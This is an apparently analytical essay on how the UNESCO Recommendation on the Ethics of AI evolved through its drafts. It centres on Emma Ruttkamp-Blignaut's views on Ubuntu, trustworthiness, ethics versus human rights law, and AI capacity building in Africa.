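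She named neither the companies nor the app, so these cases are hard to check. They also support different conclusions. The app shows what can go wrong when designers know nothing about the people they design for, and having more African drafters might help with a similar problem in guidelines. The labelling work is a matter of wages and bargaining power, which a more representative committee would not change by itself.

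### "Living in harmony" in four texts

Her main example of inclusive drafting is the value first called "living in harmony". By her account, the experts combined ideas from three parts of the world. They took the interconnectedness of human beings from ubuntu, the African idea that a person is a person through others. She explained that someone who denies another human being dignity denies their own. The experts took the harmonious coexistence of humans and nature from Latin American and Asian thought.

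She later gave a slightly different list. *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, Ruttkamp-Bloem's slides for a March 2023 workshop, lists Ubuntu, Mahayana Buddhism and Daoism. Her book chapter from the same year, which Yilma quotes, also names Ubuntu and Eastern philosophies. Neither list includes Latin America, so only the interview supports that part of the account.

The experts wrote the value into UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) and revised it in the first draft, which UNESCO sent to governments that September. The later wording appears in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June, the last day of the negotiations, and in UNESCO's printing of the adopted text (2022).

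| Text | Name of the value | How people are connected | Relations with others and with nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, May 2020 | Living in harmony | Each person is part of something larger, which suffers whenever other people are "diminished in any way" | AI should avoid conflict and violence, and should not threaten "harmonious coexistence" with nature |
| First draft, September 2020 | Living in harmony and peace | The same sentence, plus a "bond of solidarity" | Peaceful relations, consensus with others, harmony with nature |
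| Text of 25 June 2021 | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | The whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive"; solidarity stays | Peaceful relations, care for others and for nature; new protection for freedom and autonomous decision-making |
| Adopted text, November 2021 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Interconnectedness stayed in the value and was added to its title. Solidarity also stayed, as did the concern for nature, which the experts had widened in September 2020 to cover "all living creatures". By June 2021 the word "harmony" was gone from the value, along with "consensus" and a warning about harm to "humankind as a collective".

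These losses matter for the claim about Ubuntu. Yilma cites one scholarly list of Ubuntu's ideals, which consists of solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus. The experts' first draft included three of the four, but the adopted value includes only solidarity. The new reference to autonomous decision-making also moves the text closer to Western AI ethics, which critics often fault for its focus on the autonomous individual.

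The change from "diminished" to "thrives" alters the argument. Under the experts' sentence, harm to anyone is harm to everyone, which is close to what the chair said about dignity. Under the adopted sentence, the whole does well when everyone can do well. A reader could accept that and still believe that the whole is fine while a few people suffer. But enabling people to thrive requires more than leaving them unharmed. The chair seems content with the new wording, since she quotes it in her 2023 slides and concludes from it that every human should be allowed to thrive.

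### Can Ubuntu guide AI ethics?

Yilma, of the University of Leeds, doubts that Ubuntu offers a "clear, coherent and practicable framework" for AI ethics, however it is worded. A developer who learns that a person is a person through others still does not know what to build. Established methods for designing technology around chosen values need those values to have fairly definite content. Different scholars treat Ubuntu as a worldview, a doctrine or a philosophy, and its best-known formulation became popular only in the early 1990s.

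Yilma argues that UNESCO's drafters co-opted Ubuntu, and also questions whether the ethic is as widely African as its supporters need it to be. Many supporters themselves place it mainly in the south of the continent. South Africa mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution of 1993 but left it out of the current one. Yilma examined the five national AI strategies that African countries had published in English (those of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda) and found only indirect traces of Ubuntu in Benin's and none in the others.

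The survey is better evidence of whether ministries adopted Ubuntu than of whether the idea is sound. Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, before UNESCO had commissioned the Recommendation, and included no real ethical framework. Ghana's strategy relied heavily on a continental blueprint that does not address ethics. So at least two of the four strategies without Ubuntu are weak evidence that governments considered the idea and rejected it. But the findings count against the chair's remark to the Rathenau Instituut that "for us in Africa, this is a rule, telling us who we are".

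Ruttkamp-Blignaut's best answer to the criticism about vagueness is in her 2023 slides, which predate it. She treats interconnectedness as one value in a structure where values lead to principles and principles lead to policy. For instance, she connects it with the principle of fairness and with policy on gender and labour. Developers would then look to the principles and would not need to derive design rules from Ubuntu.

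This deals with the developer's problem but makes it harder to see what Ubuntu changed. The same slides connect the value, together with two others, to "basically, all other principles and all policy areas", and most of the principles, such as privacy and accountability, are common in guidelines that Ubuntu did not influence. If Ubuntu did influence the rest of the text, a likely place is the fairness principle, which gives technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced (the experts had written "obligation"), though nothing in the drafts ties that clause to Ubuntu.

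She has a stronger reply to the objection about geography. In her academic writing she accepts that it is risky to speak of Africa as a homogeneous whole, and because she appeals to Buddhism and Daoism, the value does not depend on every African society endorsing Ubuntu. That appeal also makes the value less distinctively African. The charge of co-optation is awkward to make against a group chaired by a South African philosopher.

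### Shared values, expressed differently

By 2024 Ruttkamp-Blignaut was putting less weight on any one tradition. In *Reflections on AI*, an April interview with the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute (TUM IEAI), she said that cultures articulate shared values differently. She gave the example of privacy, which people in a collectivist tradition may understand differently from people in an individualist one but still respect. She also warned against talking about cultural diversity "to the point that we don't understand each other anymore".

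Her 2023 slides contain the same example and a method to go with it. She calls culture a "calculus of values", a tool for interpreting what a value requires in a given place and predicting whether people there will follow a rule. She gives no worked calculation, so the calculus is more a metaphor than a procedure. Still, it gives drafters a practical reason to consult widely, since people are more likely to follow rules they recognise as their own.

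Early drafting of the Recommendation partly reflected this view, but later edits removed some of that language. In the first draft, the experts wanted privacy protected "both at the personal and collective level", but that phrase was gone by June 2021. In the preamble, a concern about neglecting "cultural and ethical pluralism" was narrowed to "cultural pluralism". These edits are small, but they suggest that governments were more comfortable with cultural pluralism than with ethical pluralism.

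### Trustworthiness as something to earn

Ruttkamp-Blignaut told the Rathenau Instituut that Europeans concentrate on whether an AI system is robust, safe and accurate. She regards trustworthiness as "socio-technical", meaning that it also depends on how people and systems affect one another. She said that trustworthiness goes together with respect for users, and that companies have to earn trust in every context and keep earning it. Her description of Europeans is somewhat unfair, because the European Commission's expert group on AI had included human oversight, privacy and diversity among its 2019 requirements for trustworthy AI.

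The experts' first version, from May 2020, is very close to her words. The experts listed trustworthiness among the values, called it "a socio-technical concept", and wrote that trust "has to be earned in each use context". She may have helped write the passage, or she may have repeated in the interview what the group had agreed.

In September 2020 the experts themselves moved trustworthiness from the list of values to an introductory paragraph, where they described it as the outcome of putting all the principles into practice. This arguably fits Ruttkamp-Blignaut's view, since she had linked trust to privacy, inclusiveness and human oversight. But they also removed the sentence about earning trust, which was the clearest demand on companies.

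The new paragraph called for monitoring by governments, companies, "independent civil society" and others. By June 2021, "the relevant stakeholders as appropriate" had replaced this list, so the Recommendation no longer guarantees civil society a role in monitoring. The idea that people should have good reason to trust AI appears in all four texts. The experts made the largest cut themselves in this case, whereas "living in harmony" was weakened after they had handed over the draft.

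### Ethics and human rights law

Ruttkamp-Blignaut told the Rathenau Instituut that values are not legal norms but should guide the people who shape those norms. She thought ethics was urgently needed for a fast-moving technology because it could adapt faster than international law. She also said that all legislation should comply with human rights.

Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, thought this approach was risky. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, published on 30 April 2021, it argued that human rights law already covers most of the harms in question, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. GPD said a separate ethical standard implies that the law is inadequate, which some governments would welcome as an excuse to avoid their obligations. It wanted the drafters to build on human rights law and remove undefined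 terms such as "quality of life" and "just" societies.

The experts' version of the harmony value did not contain the word "just", but GPD objected to a call for "just" societies in the version that governments received before the negotiations. UNESCO's secretariat had probably added the word by then, while working through the states' written comments.

In an April 2024 interview with TUM IEAI, Ruttkamp-Blignaut called AI ethics "the enabler of responsible AI" and "the first kind of flag" for human rights breaches. She conceded that ethics is soft law and sometimes cannot do what human rights law can. By then she also sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and she pointed out that its December 2023 interim report treats international law as the baseline for governing AI.

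Her reply makes a good point about timing, because if a new system harms people in a way that no court has yet considered, someone has to notice the harm first. But she offered no case in which ethicists warned of a harm before lawyers did. Her description of ethics at its best also does little to address GPD's worry, which was about governments that use ethical language in bad faith.

The disagreement may also be narrower than it looks. In the same interview she said that AI ethics exists to protect human agency, and that people have "ethical entitlements" that place positive duties on governments and on everyone else who develops or uses AI. An entitlement that imposes duties is much like a right. GPD could fairly ask why she doesn't call it one, and she could answer that nobody has legislated for it yet. She also discusses the subject in *What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?*, an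 undated talk credited to Ruttkamp-Bloem, which covers how AI ethics helps to uphold human rights law and how it relates to AI safety.

Governments moved the text partway towards GPD's position. In the experts' first draft, ethical principles could "powerfully shape" policy and legal norms, but in the preamble of the adopted text (UNESCO, 2021), they "can help develop and implement" them. The adopted text also omits the experts' refusal to equate ethics with law or human rights. Yet it still describes ethics as a "dynamic basis" for judging AI and gives values "a powerful role" in shaping legal norms. It keeps both terms GPD wanted removed and doesn't define them, though the interconnectedness value now has to be "consistent with human rights and fundamental freedoms".

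### Capacity building and later work

GPD had also complained that the draft contained around 100 policy recommendations with no order of priority. Ruttkamp-Blignaut told the Rathenau Instituut that the first priority for Africa is capacity building, because people cannot discuss the ethics of AI if they do not know what AI is.

Public awareness programmes in Africa tend to reach only people in cities, and not the poorest of them. Ruttkamp-Blignaut therefore wanted trained "ambassadors" to visit rural communities, as Rwanda had already arranged and South Africa was trying to. Some of the people they met would have no electricity and would never have seen a mobile phone. She admitted that many would have more pressing needs, but said AI would affect their lives anyway. She wanted ordinary people to ask questions. Johannesburg, for example, is full of surveillance cameras, and she wanted residents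 to demand to know what happens to the footage.

In April 2024 Ruttkamp-Blignaut told TUM IEAI that the biggest misconception about AI was that it had reached human level or was very close. As of December 2026 her remark is out of date for some kinds of work, because AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures. She raised the point because people were telling her that generative AI would transform African education for the good. She replied that many rural children would have no access to it, and that others would use it without a teacher to help them judge unreliable answers. This concern holds up better, since improved models may make fewer errors but do not give children internet access or a teacher.

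Her later statements extend the same concerns. In an essay quoted by Downes (2025), from a collection on AI and digital inequalities, she names digital poverty, "the creation of monolithic societies" and misinformation as major obstacles to good policy. Downes found the collection as a whole a bit lazy because it mostly lists known problems of global justice and applies them to AI. That criticism would be fair of some of her more general statements, but not of the Tanzanian app or the cameras.

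In May 2025, Ruttkamp-Blignaut gave a talk on justice between generations and "algorithmic colonialism" (announced in RAISE Institute's *Responsible AI*, 2025). She had linked justice between generations to Africa in 2024, explaining that the continent has the youngest population of any, so its people will live longest with the rules governments make now.

She was able to act on these views in some of her later posts. She chaired COMEST, and according to HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, she contributed to the tools for implementing the Recommendation. According to her 2023 slides, these tools include UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness and a roster of experts it can send to countries that need training. A CV published by the University of Edinburgh lists about $343,000 in funding, shared with her, for a UNESCO Chair called "AI for Community Resilience".
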